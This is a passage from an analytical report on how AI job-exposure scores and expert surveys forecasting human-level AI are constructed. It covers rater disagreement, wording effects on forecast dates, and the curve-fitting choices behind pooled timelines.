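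Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, tried other weights on the GPT-4 ratings and counted the US workers in occupations with a score above 0.5. They found 5.5 million with a weight of 0, 10.5 million with 0.25, 36.2 million with 0.5 and 74.1 million with 1. The jump between 0.25 and 0.5 comes from occupations where most of the exposure depends on software. For example, an occupation with 10 percent E1 tasks and 90 percent E2 tasks scores 0.55 with a weight of 0.5 and 0.33 with a weight of 0.25.

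Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the weight because it expresses how much unrealised potential should count as exposure today. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless estimated it by comparing exposure scores from nine language models with British workers' reports of using AI. For most of the models, the implied weight was below 0.5. Excluding one outlier, the weights ranged from about −0.1 to 0.7 and averaged about a third. The estimates were imprecise, and for six of the nine models they were consistent with 0.5. They are compatible with Mouchel and colleagues' argument, because the survey answers can show how much E2 tasks contributed to AI use in 2023 and 2024, but not how much credit to give to software that nobody had built by then.

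### Human raters against GPT-4

The human raters in "GPTs are GPTs" were the researchers, who labelled clearly physical activities, and contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that this group was familiar with language models but not occupationally diverse.

The humans mostly rated general work activities, usually without seeing which occupations they belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, covers both a casino cashier, who deals with customers in person, and an online merchant, who can do everything by computer. GPT-4 rated individual tasks and was told the occupation for each. Some of the disagreement between the humans and GPT-4 may therefore come from different information rather than different judgement. But Eloundou and colleagues had adjusted GPT-4's prompt to improve its agreement with a sample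 of their own labels, so some of the agreement comes from that adjustment.

| Score | Tasks on which humans and GPT-4 agree | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| α | 80.8 percent | 0.22 |
| β | 65.6 percent | 0.59 |
| ζ | 82.1 percent | 0.65 |

Most of the apparently high agreement on α between humans and GPT-4 could be due to chance. If humans labelled a random 15 percent of tasks E1 and GPT-4 labelled a random 14 percent, they would agree on about 75 percent of tasks, mainly because both would usually choose another label. Actual agreement is less than 6 percentage points higher, which implies that only about 5 percent of tasks received an E1 from both. GPT-4 therefore agreed with about a third of the humans' E1 labels. The humans and GPT-4 mostly disagree about which tasks are directly exposed, even though their ratings produce almost the same average α.

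For ζ, chance agreement would be about 50 percent, so 82 percent is much stronger evidence of real agreement. The human raters and GPT-4 broadly agreed about where language models could eventually help, but not about where the model alone would be enough. GPT-4 was also more likely to label everything in an occupation as exposed, giving 86 occupations a ζ of 100 percent, compared with 15 for the human raters.

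A slightly different prompt also changed GPT-4's answers. Across the 750 occupations compared, GPT-4's average β was 0.33 with the main prompt and 0.26 with the alternative. The human average was 0.29, so the change of wording moved GPT-4's average from above the human one to below it.

### How the ILO revised its index

For the 2023 version of its index, the International Labour Organization (ILO) relied on GPT-4 to score the tasks of each occupation. For the revised version, *Generative AI and jobs* (2025), it combined model predictions with data on tasks and human judgement. Harrington, in *What ILO’s Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*, reports that the revision drew on nearly 30,000 tasks and more than 50,000 human assessments.

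The researchers surveyed workers and held several rounds of discussion with a small group of international experts, according to a summary from Aix-Marseille University. They then built an AI assistant that used the results to predict scores for the tasks listed under the international ISCO codes. They also used several AI tools to balance experts' assessments against those of people in the jobs, according to the European University Institute's *ILO Working Paper*. The language models in the new version therefore work much like Frey and Osborne's classifier, extending human judgements to cases people have not rated.

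The 2025 index also changed the presentation, sorting exposed occupations into four levels, or gradients. About 25 percent of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure, but only 3.3 percent are in the highest gradient (Párraga Pérez, 2025, *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*). Someone could honestly quote either number as the share of workers exposed to generative AI.

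The revision gives human evidence a much larger role, but we can't tell how much that evidence changed the results, because the ILO updated the language models, the task data and the categories at the same time. The task data came from Poland, so applying the results worldwide assumes that a task is about as exposed in other countries as it is there.

### Replacing the model, the prompt or the rubric

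Some recent studies isolate the effect of the choice of model better by having several models rate the same tasks. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) used the rubric from "GPTs are GPTs" with three leading models. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models fell as low as 57 percent. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that average exposure ranged from 14 to 51 percent of a job's tasks. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that the exposure score for economists was 10 percent in the original GPT-4 ratings, just over 50 percent with GPT-5 and 80 percent with Claude.

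Henseke and colleagues tested nine models from three companies. The models rated 44 kinds of task in each of 25 British occupational groups, or 1,100 combinations. Each model gave a probability for each of E0 to E3 instead of choosing one label. A task counted as exposed if the time saving was at least 25 percent. The researchers then weighted the tasks by how important workers said they were in their own jobs.

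The share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending only on the model. The rankings were much more stable, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between pairs of models. The models' average scores for British jobs ranged from 0.29 to 0.46, all below 0.5, so somewhat higher scores throughout could move many jobs above 0.5 without changing their order.

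Henseke and colleagues also changed one part of the rating process at a time. The table shows how consistently a single rating ranks the 1,100 combinations, where 1 means a perfectly reproducible ranking.

| What changes | Consistency of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.96 |
| Random seed, GPT-4o | 0.89 |
| Prompt wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 |
| Model version, OpenAI | 0.84 |
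| Model version, Google | 0.75 |
| Company | 0.76 |

Repeating a prompt with the same model is a poor test of reliability because the ranking barely changes. Replacing one Google model with another changes the ranking about as much as switching to another company's model.

The rubric also affects the ratings. When Henseke and colleagues raised the required time saving from 25 to 50 percent, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29 to 4 percent, but the ranking of the 1,100 combinations had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking at 25 percent. Using the original rubric from "GPTs are GPTs", which asks for a single label, changed the ranking more. The resulting ratings had a correlation of only 0.57 with the same model's usual ratings, lower than the correlation between any two of the nine models.

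Mouchel and colleagues tested how extra information affects models' ratings. Seven freely downloadable models rated 18,796 US tasks, first from the task and occupation descriptions alone and then with added context. This included relevant news and research, six facts about working conditions, and an instruction to split the task into parts and base the label on the part that took the most time. They also combined the models in two ways, using either equal weights or weights chosen to match how often people use the Claude chatbot for each task.

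| Share of US workers in occupations above 0.5 | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 52.8 percent | 29.9 percent |
| Weights fitted to Claude use | 38.2 percent | 23.0 percent |

With equal weights, the context lowers the share by 23 percentage points. We can't tell whether the news, the working conditions or the instruction had the most effect, because they changed together. Fitting the weights also lowers the share, largely because only 7.6 percent of the tasks had any recorded use, which led the fitting procedure to give about half of the total weight to the model with the lowest scores.

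Adding context did not clearly improve the ranking. Mouchel and colleagues checked whether each version scored physical tasks lower than other tasks, using a classification that did not rely on Claude data. With equal weights, the AUC was 0.92 without context and 0.89 with it, compared with 0.82 for the 2023 GPT-4 ratings. The newer ratings did better than the old ones, but adding context mainly lowered the tasks' scores.

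Models don't always differ this much. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) had three models rate how well AI could learn tasks through reinforcement learning, meaning training by trial and reward. Their scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 for tasks and about 0.97 for occupations, and the highest model average was only 14 percent above the lowest. One likely reason is that a task automatically scored zero if a model judged it physically infeasible. If the models agreed about most of these tasks, the shared zeros would have raised the correlations. The result still suggests that a narrower question with a clear exclusion rule can reduce disagreement, although the paper did not measure exposure in the usual sense.

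### Correlations between rival indices

A low correlation between two indices may mean that one is wrong or that they measure different things. Henseke and colleagues compared the ranking from their nine models with several older indices. The last two rows of the table come from *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, which examines an index by the economist Michael Webb that measures how closely the text of AI patents matches descriptions of tasks.

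| Indices | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Henseke and colleagues, Frey and Osborne | −0.58 |
| Henseke and colleagues, Webb's index for robots | −0.47 |
| Henseke and colleagues, suitability for machine learning | 0.21 |
| Henseke and colleagues, "GPTs are GPTs" (human ratings) | 0.76 |
| Henseke and colleagues, "GPTs are GPTs" (GPT-4 ratings) | 0.75 |
| Webb's index for AI, AIOE | 0.03 |
| Webb's index for AI, "GPTs are GPTs" | −0.03 |

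The negative correlation with Frey and Osborne is unsurprising, because they treated originality and persuasion as protection from automation, whereas language models help most with reading and writing. A research brief, *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), describes the same reversal, with exposure higher in lower-paid routine work on older measures and in analytical and managerial work on newer ones. Replacing an old index with a new one therefore changes which workers appear exposed, as well as how many.

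Webb's near-zero correlations are more troubling because all three indices in those rows are meant to measure AI. His patents predate ChatGPT, which may explain some of the difference, but AIOE was also designed before ChatGPT. The other explanation is that ratings by people or language models partly measure how much thinking and writing a job involves, whether or not AI can do it. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* recommends that researchers who use such ratings control for this. It does not claim that the patent index is more accurate, since nobody has validated that index either.

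The human and GPT-4 ratings in "GPTs are GPTs" have almost the same correlation with the newer index. If language models shared a distinctive way of rating work, the GPT-4 ratings should correlate more strongly with that index than the human ratings do. The similar correlations are mildly reassuring, but they can't rule out a mistake that people and models share, because GPT-4's prompt had been tuned to match human labels.

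### The case for and against language-model raters

Language models make it practical to rate every task in the economy several times. Mouchel and colleagues generated about 263,000 ratings with models that each fit on a single graphics processor. A research team could not put that many questions to AI experts. The models can also explain each rating, so critics can look for errors in the reasoning, and researchers can re-rate a task when new evidence appears.

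Models are also consistent. GPT-4o's reliability was 0.89 when it repeated the same ratings, while the alpha among the 52 experts was 0.54. Comparing these figures is unfair because the first measures one model's agreement with itself and the second measures agreement between different people. The reliability of about 0.75 across the nine models is a closer counterpart to the experts' alpha, though it comes from different tasks and a different statistic.

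Averaging several models reduces some errors. Henseke and colleagues represent the rating that model r gives to case c as

G_c(r) = G\*_c + b_c + δ_c(r) + u_c(r)

Here G\*_c is the true exposure, b_c is an error that all the models share, δ_c(r) is an error typical of a particular company or version, and u_c(r) is an error specific to that model and case. Averaging over many models shrinks the last two terms but leaves b_c unchanged.

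If one rating has a reliability of 0.75, the standard formula gives the average of nine ratings a reliability of 9 × 0.75 / (1 + 8 × 0.75), or 0.96, which matches what Henseke and colleagues found. But if all nine models overrated every negotiation task by 0.2, the average would also be 0.2 too high, and the reliability would still be 0.96. Henseke and colleagues suggest this could happen because the models' training data probably include articles about which jobs are exposed to AI. The models may repeat the conventional view instead of assessing the tasks. Human experts who read the same articles have this problem too, but it's easier to find people with different backgrounds than leading language models with very different training data.

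New model versions also make scores harder to compare over time. If a new model gives economists a higher score than GPT-4 did, AI may have become better at economists' work, or the new model may simply rate the same technology higher. The question itself changes if the rubric refers to the most powerful model available. As *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out, the scores from "GPTs are GPTs" describe language models of early 2023, though people still use them without that qualification. But Yin and colleagues warn that rerunning the old rubric with a new model introduces a bias relative to the original scores. A better approach would be to have the old and new models both rate the technology of 2023 and then both rate today's. Comparing the two models' ratings of the same technology would show the effect of changing the rater, while comparing one model's ratings of both technologies would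 show the change in exposure. This requires access to the old model, which is a good reason to use models that anyone can download and keep.

High agreement between raters would not show that their ratings are right. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* notes that researchers can't yet compare exposure scores with evidence of their accuracy. Records of what people use AI for could help test the scores, but *Who Uses AI?* (2026) shows that usage measures depend on the platform and date. Anthropic's measure of Claude use also counts a task only if it scored at least 0.5 in "GPTs are GPTs". A task that GPT-4 labelled E0 in 2023 therefore counts as unused even if people often use Claude for it, which makes the measure a poor test of GPT-4's labels.

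In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), Mouchel's team argues that ratings need outside evidence, regular checks, and a rationale that others can inspect. The most direct outside evidence comes from workers judging finished output, as in the evaluations that Mertens and colleagues collect. Researchers could collect these judgments for only a random sample of tasks and use them to estimate how much a model overrates or underrates each type of work, including any error that all models share.

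Yin's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* recommends publishing a range of estimates, instead of one number, until someone does this. Henseke and colleagues also convert their scores to percentile ranks, because the models agree more on how the scores rank than on how high they are. But ranks can't show how many jobs are exposed, because half of all workers will always rank in the upper half, whether AI could do nearly everything or nothing.

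## Wording the question put to machine-learning researchers

Wording also affects the dates that researchers give for human-level AI. AI Impacts asked AI researchers almost identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and gave randomly chosen groups different versions of some of them, which makes it possible to measure the effect. In 2023, two questions that seem to describe the same achievement produced dates 69 years apart.

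### Invitations, replies and non-replies

For its surveys, AI Impacts writes individually to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. The first two surveys covered the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. The later ones added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research.

| Survey | Authors invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
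| 2016 | Two venues | 352 | Above 15 percent |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at two venues | 738 | Above 11 percent |
| 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 | 15 percent |
| 2024 | Six venues | 1,580 | 10 percent |

The first two rates are lower bounds. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the 2016 rate was somewhat higher than the 2023 rate. Grace and colleagues sent the 2023 survey to more than three times as many people as the 2022 survey.

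The 2024 survey's results came out in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and then removed people it had invited by mistake. The 2023 survey was larger, although AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the 2024 survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time.

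For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues offered one pilot group $50 and another nothing. The paid group replied substantially more often, so Grace and colleagues offered the money to everybody. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which gave people with strong views on AI risk less reason to opt in.

About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey, and on average 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it. Researchers from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample, so the longer invitation list probably doesn't explain why the forecast dates moved earlier in 2023.

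The 85 percent who never replied are a bigger worry. AI Impacts looked up demographic details for many of them and found that people with undergraduate degrees from Asia were only 84 percent as likely to take part as the average invitee. The Asia-educated researchers who did take part expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents. Even so, if 40 percent of the people invited had studied in Asia, correcting the imbalance would move the average date by less than a year.

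Opinions could bias the sample in ways that demographics don't reveal. AI Impacts points out that respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of human extinction, 5 percent, as the whole sample. That is good evidence that worried people did not determine the extinction figure, but it is weak evidence about the forecast dates, because someone can be unworried about AI and still expect it very soon.

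The 2024 survey probably also underrepresents researchers at leading AI companies, because those companies have been publishing less at the six venues. These researchers seem likely to expect HLMI sooner than academics do, though the survey can't test this. If they do, 2042 is too late as a summary of opinion in the whole field.

### Every task and every occupation

HLMI and FAOL both require unaided machines to work "better and more cheaply than human workers", HLMI at every task and FAOL in every occupation. Both definitions include an instruction to ignore anything for which being human is an inherent advantage, such as serving on a jury.

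If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. HLMI would then guarantee FAOL, so FAOL would have to be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. FAOL would therefore reach 50 percent probability no later than HLMI, and possibly earlier, since some tasks aren't part of anybody's job.

Deciding what to do next and fitting the results together are also tasks, so the need for them doesn't show that an occupation is more than a list of tasks. The FAOL definition itself refers to an occupation as "the task" that machines would carry out. Grace and colleagues accept that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable, and conclude only that HLMI seems to imply FAOL or to mean that FAOL is close.

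The respondents' dates are nowhere near close.

| Survey | HLMI, 50 percent year | FAOL, 50 percent year | Years until HLMI | Years until FAOL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 38 | 142 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 24 | 93 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 18 | 74 | 4.1 |

FAOL has stayed about four times as far away as HLMI, even though the gap between them has shrunk from 104 years to 56. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that researchers are becoming more consistent. Whatever causes the gap seems to multiply the waiting time by a fairly constant factor, and two years of rapid progress in AI did not weaken this effect.

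Differences between the respondents can't explain the 69-year gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, and 1,714 people answered the one about HLMI and 774 the one about FAOL. Two random groups of that size would not differ by that much on the same question.

### Possible reasons for the gap

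Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The gap between the two forecasts opens too early for this to be the main cause, though it might lead someone who fears a world war to give a later date for FAOL. The HLMI curve reaches 10 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2047, so it is probably near 30 percent in 2037, when the FAOL curve reaches only 10 percent. For disruption to explain that difference, respondents would have to think it had about a two-in-three chance of stopping progress by 2037.

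Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Other answers in the survey count against this. Respondents were not especially pessimistic about physical work: they gave a 50 percent chance that AI could install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, well before their date for HLMI. When they named an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, the most common answers were these:

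| Occupational group | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

If physical work were delaying FAOL, we would expect construction or repair to be near the top.

The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job is likely to give a late date for all jobs. No such questions preceded the HLMI question, so respondents may have pictured typical tasks, even though "every task" includes the hardest one.

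The dates for particular tasks support this explanation. In 2023, the combined forecast gave AI a 50 percent chance of proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals within 22 years, reaching HLMI within 24, and solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27. As a group, the researchers expected machines to surpass people at every task three years before machines solved one of these famous problems. This suggests that respondents give an earlier date for "every task" than they would if they first considered some hard ones, although the forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because people haven't solved these problems either.

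On this view, the FAOL date could be the better answer to the literal question because it comes from people who had thought about difficult cases. But examples can also mislead. AI researchers put computing and mathematics at the top of the list of jobs that would last longest, which may reflect the bias towards familiar jobs that Lippolis suspected in the Oxford raters. The earlier question about AI researchers may also have made them think of computing.

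The other promising explanation is that respondents forecast adoption, although both definitions included an instruction to consider only feasibility. "Full automation of labor" suggests an economy without workers, which could take many decades to develop after the technology exists. Legal and social obstacles could plausibly delay automation for 69 years after machines can do every task, but it is hard to think of a technical obstacle that would. There is little evidence for this explanation. Grace and colleagues raise it because of their experience testing the questions, but they don't report how many people misread them. It also requires respondents to have followed the instruction for HLMI but forgotten it for FAOL.

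The job examples and the adoption reading could both contribute to the gap between the FAOL and HLMI dates. The 2023 survey can't separate their effects because it didn't vary the differences between the two questions one at a time. A future survey could ask one random group about FAOL without the job examples and another about HLMI after presenting the examples. If the examples were responsible, the first group's date would move earlier and the second group's later. If respondents were thinking of adoption, removing the examples would make little difference.

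### Naming the years or naming the probabilities

AI Impacts has tested a smaller change of wording directly by asking each timing question in two forms. For HLMI, respondents given the fixed-probabilities form estimate how many years it will take to reach a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of HLMI, while those given the fixed-years form estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent got the same form throughout the survey, to avoid confusion.

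In the 2023 survey, researchers forecast HLMI in 17 years when the question fixed the probabilities and in 34 years when it fixed the years. Using only one form would have changed the headline forecast from 2047 to 2040 or 2057. The 17-year difference between the forms is larger than the 13-year fall in the forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which was the biggest change from one survey to the next.

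The question's form does not seem to explain the fall. Each survey used both forms, and even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. Comparing surveys is therefore safer than relying on any one date, if the questions stay the same. Grace and colleagues also tested the fall in the FAOL forecast from 2164 to 2116 and found it significant (p = 0.005), but they ran the test only for people given the fixed-probabilities form.

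Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found a similar effect in a separate survey from 2019. They contacted all 2,652 authors at the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML conferences and obtained usable HLMI forecasts from 289. Fixed-probabilities questions gave timelines 57 percent shorter than fixed-years questions, so a researcher who would put HLMI 40 years away on the fixed-years form would be expected to put it about 17 years away on the other. In a regression that included respondents' backgrounds and features of the survey, only the form of the question significantly predicted the dates.

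The longest horizon in the AI Impacts question about HLMI is 40 years, because of a mistake in 2016 that later surveys kept for consistency. Zhang and colleagues used 50 years for these 289 respondents. The effect appears in both surveys, so it doesn't depend on which of these two horizons is used.

AI Impacts also used both forms for the narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and for the four occupations. Fixed-years questions have systematically produced later dates in its surveys. This effect is harder to measure for any one task than for HLMI, because each task received only about 250 estimates in 2023, or roughly 125 for each form.

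One possible reason for the effect is that respondents are influenced by the numbers in the question. Ten years may seem soon for such a large change, so they give it a low probability, while "an even chance" may lead them to name a date within their own careers. Another possible reason is that asking for a year makes it harder to express doubt that HLMI will ever arrive. A researcher who suspects it never will can still give it a 30 percent chance within 40 years, but when asked for a year, must name one by which it is 90 percent likely. Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" instead, which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years, but others may have written down a distant year.

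A researcher with a settled view would give compatible answers to both forms of the question. If she thinks HLMI has a 20 percent chance of arriving within 10 years, 50 percent within 25 and 65 percent within 40, her 50 percent year is 25 years away whichever form we use. A twofold difference between randomly assigned groups suggests that many researchers have no such forecast in mind and construct one while answering. Their answers still contain information, but the published curve looks more precise than the opinions behind it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains the further choices involved in fitting and averaging the curves.

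Grace and colleagues themselves count these effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They also cite an extreme case from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of almost a million when the question included examples of improbable events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, which may protect them from errors that large, but their answers still showed a twofold difference in the HLMI date.

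### An easier definition and the same date

Respondents can also fail to react to a wording change that should affect their forecasts. Zhang and colleagues defined human-level machine intelligence for their 289 respondents as machines collectively doing more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is much easier to achieve than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, because it leaves out the hardest tenth of tasks, which could take decades, and does not require machines to be cheaper.

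The milestone in the 2019 survey was easier than the one in the 2016 survey, so its forecast date should have been earlier. But when Zhang and colleagues analysed both surveys in the same way, the year by which researchers gave a 50 percent chance of reaching the milestone was 2060 for the easier one and 2058 for the harder one. Either the researchers paid little attention to the details of the definition, or expectations had shifted later by 2019, cancelling out the effect of the easier question.

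Zhang and colleagues also recontacted the 352 people who had answered in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 gave forecasts that could be matched to their earlier ones. This group received the original, harder definition and the same question form as before. Their 50 percent year for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, which fits the second possibility, that opinion had moved later, but the change was not statistically significant.

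A non-significant result from 49 people doesn't show that they kept their old views. A standard test with that many people has an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift only if the average change is at least 0.4 times the standard deviation of individual changes. If individual dates typically moved by 40 years in one direction or the other, the test would miss an average shift of 14 years about a third of the time.

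The 49 people may not be typical either. They are 14 percent of the original respondents, and people who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply the second time. Splitting them by question form would leave even smaller groups, so the panel is a poor test of which form tracks changes of opinion better. The 14-year shift is a reason to repeat the exercise with more people, but it is not enough to show whether the field as a whole became more cautious between 2016 and 2019.

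### Predicting the panel's answer

A 2025 dispute about another survey concerned what the respondents had been forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes LEAP as a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and technologists, with the general public for comparison. One question described scenarios for AI in 2030, including one of "rapid" progress. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would say that this scenario was the closest match to reality, not how likely the scenario was.

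The average expert predicted 23 percent. The Institute first reported this, without qualification, as the chance experts gave the rapid scenario. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including the blogger titotal, objected that the panelists had answered a different question, and titotal later published a detailed breakdown of the error.

The Institute responded by changing the text of both the report and its forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. In the corrected version, the average expert predicts that 23 percent of panelists "will say the state of AI most closely mirrors" the rapid scenario. The forecasts stayed the same, because the panelists had answered the question as it was worded.

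The correction matters because a predicted share can correspond to very different probabilities. Let P be the probability of rapid progress, a the share of panelists who would choose the rapid scenario if progress had been rapid, and b the share who would choose it if progress had been slower. The expected share is

S = P × a + (1 − P) × b

With S at 23 percent, the probability depends on how well the panel would recognise rapid progress:

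| Would choose "rapid" if progress was rapid (a) | Would choose "rapid" if it was not (b) | Implied probability of rapid progress (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0 percent | 26 percent |
| 80 percent | 10 percent | 19 percent |
| 80 percent | 20 percent | 5 percent |

The share equals the probability if everyone would agree on what had happened, because a is then 100 percent and b is zero. Such agreement is unlikely when a scenario contains many separate claims, since some could come true while others fail. A panelist who is sure that progress will be moderate might still predict 23 percent because they expect some colleagues to be easily impressed.

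The error can also go the other way. The formula assumes that panelists report the average of the shares they consider possible, but some may report the most likely one. A panelist who sees a 40 percent chance of unmistakably rapid progress might then answer with a share close to zero, because in the most likely case almost nobody would choose the rapid scenario.

Predicting colleagues' answers is a different skill from predicting technology. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers' forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive varied widely, but only 10 percent of those who answered a question about disagreement thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the timing.

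The Institute's question has a sensible purpose. No instrument can measure whether AI progress was "rapid", so somebody has to judge, and a panel vote gives a definite result against which to score the forecasts. But the Institute could use the same vote to score answers to a question about probability: how likely is it that more than half of the panel will choose the rapid scenario? The answer would still concern the panel's opinion, but it would be the probability of a clearly defined event.

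For milestones with a clear outcome, a survey can ask for the probability directly. When the panel estimated whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a likelihood of 81 percent and another quarter only 30 percent, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The experts disagreed widely, but about what AI would achieve in mathematics rather than how other panelists would vote. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute returned to the rapid scenario in its survey of April and May 2026 and asked about its timing. Before comparing those answers with the 23 percent, readers need to check whether the panelists were predicting the scenario itself or other panelists' votes.

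## Combining researchers' answers into one date

The surveyors got the 2047 date for HLMI by fitting a curve to each respondent's three answers and averaging the curves, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains. They needed curves because one question format yields probabilities and the other yields years, and the two can't be averaged directly. Adamczewski, who re-analysed the survey, adds that even fixed-years answers from different surveys refer to different dates, because "in 10 years" meant 2032 in one survey and 2033 in the next.

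### Fitting a curve to three answers

AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, a common model for waiting times. It has two parameters, a shape k and a scale θ, which is measured in years. The probability that the milestone arrives within t years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 1. If k is a whole number, the curve describes the time needed to complete k steps in a row, each taking θ years on average. With k = 1, a milestone that hasn't arrived yet is equally likely to arrive in any coming year. With a larger k, a very early arrival is unlikely.

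To fit the curve, a computer searches for the k and θ that minimise the squared gaps between the respondent's probabilities p and the curve:

Σ (p_i − F(t_i))²

A respondent who gave the median answers to the three fixed-probabilities questions would put the chance of HLMI at 10 percent within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 50. The best fit to these answers has k of about 1.6 and θ of about 15.5 years.

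| Years from the survey | Respondent's answer | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 percent | 9 percent |
| 20 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 50 | 90 percent | 90 percent |

This is a good fit, but a curve with two parameters can't pass through every set of three points. Adamczewski found that the typical fit was acceptable but more than 15 percent of fits were extremely poor. In the worst cases, the curve passed exactly through two of the points and missed the third, which was always the 10 or the 90 percent point. For example, one respondent gave a milestone a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98 percent.

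Squared error allows this because a gap of 10 percentage points counts the same everywhere on the scale. Moving someone's answer from 90 to 99.98 percent adds no more error than moving it from 50 to 60 percent. Adamczewski prefers the log loss, which reverses the sign of the formula behind the logit and fractional models of job ratings. Under log loss, the first move is about 26 times as bad as the second.

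### Inconsistent answers and "never"

Some answers could not be fitted as given. Grace and colleagues converted calendar years into waiting times, so "2033" became 10, and treated "<20" as 20. They also removed answers in which the probability fell over time, since a milestone can't be less likely to have been reached by a later date. In total, 196 people gave at least one such answer.

A few respondents may have thought they had to divide 100 percent between the three periods. Someone who entered 20, 30 and 50 percent for this reason meant a 50 percent chance within the first two periods, but the surveyors would read it as 30 percent. Grace and colleagues removed answers that added up to 100 percent only if the same person had also given probabilities that fell from one period to the next somewhere in the survey, which was true of seven people. Answers from anyone else who made this mistake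 are still in the data and give dates that are too late.

Grace and colleagues entered 100 million years for answers of "never" and report that their results were not sensitive to the exact number. Very few people seem to have given that answer. The mean answer for when FAOL becomes 50 percent likely was 784,000 years away, while the median was 70 years. About 390 people answered this form of the question, so three entries of 100 million would be enough to produce that mean.

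The gamma curve handles answers of "never" badly because it always approaches 100 percent eventually. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 10 percent chance within 10 years and a 50 percent chance within 30, but says it will never be 90 percent likely. The best-fitting curve passes through the first two points but reaches 90 percent in just under 70 years, so it omits the respondent's doubt that HLMI is possible at all.

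### Medians beyond the last year in the question

Fixed-probabilities respondents state their own 50 percent year. For fixed-years respondents, that year has to be read from the curve, and if they give less than 50 percent for the last year in the question, it lies beyond the years they were asked about.

The median answers to the fixed-years question about FAOL were 0 percent within 10 years, 2 percent within 20 and 10 percent within 50. A gamma curve through the last two points reaches 50 percent after about 160 years. A log-normal curve through the same points, another common choice for waiting times, reaches 50 percent after about 230 years. Both curves give less than 1 percent at 10 years, so these answers provide almost no reason to prefer one, even though the choice changes the median by about 70 years.

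Adamczewski doesn't count how many medians are extrapolated, but his tables of raw answers let us set limits on the number. For FAOL, at least half of the fixed-years respondents gave 10 percent or less for the last year, and at least 15 percent gave 60 percent or more. So between 50 and 85 percent of the fixed-years respondents must have an extrapolated median, which is roughly 25 to 43 percent of everyone who answered about FAOL. For HLMI, the median answer for the last year, 40 years ahead, was exactly 50 percent, so at most half of the fixed-years respondents have an extrapolated median.

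The pooled dates differ in the same way. The HLMI date is 24 years after the survey, well within the range that respondents considered. The FAOL date, 2116, is 93 years after the survey, and no fixed-years respondent gave a probability beyond 50 years. About half of the individual curves that determine the FAOL date are therefore extrapolations by 2116.

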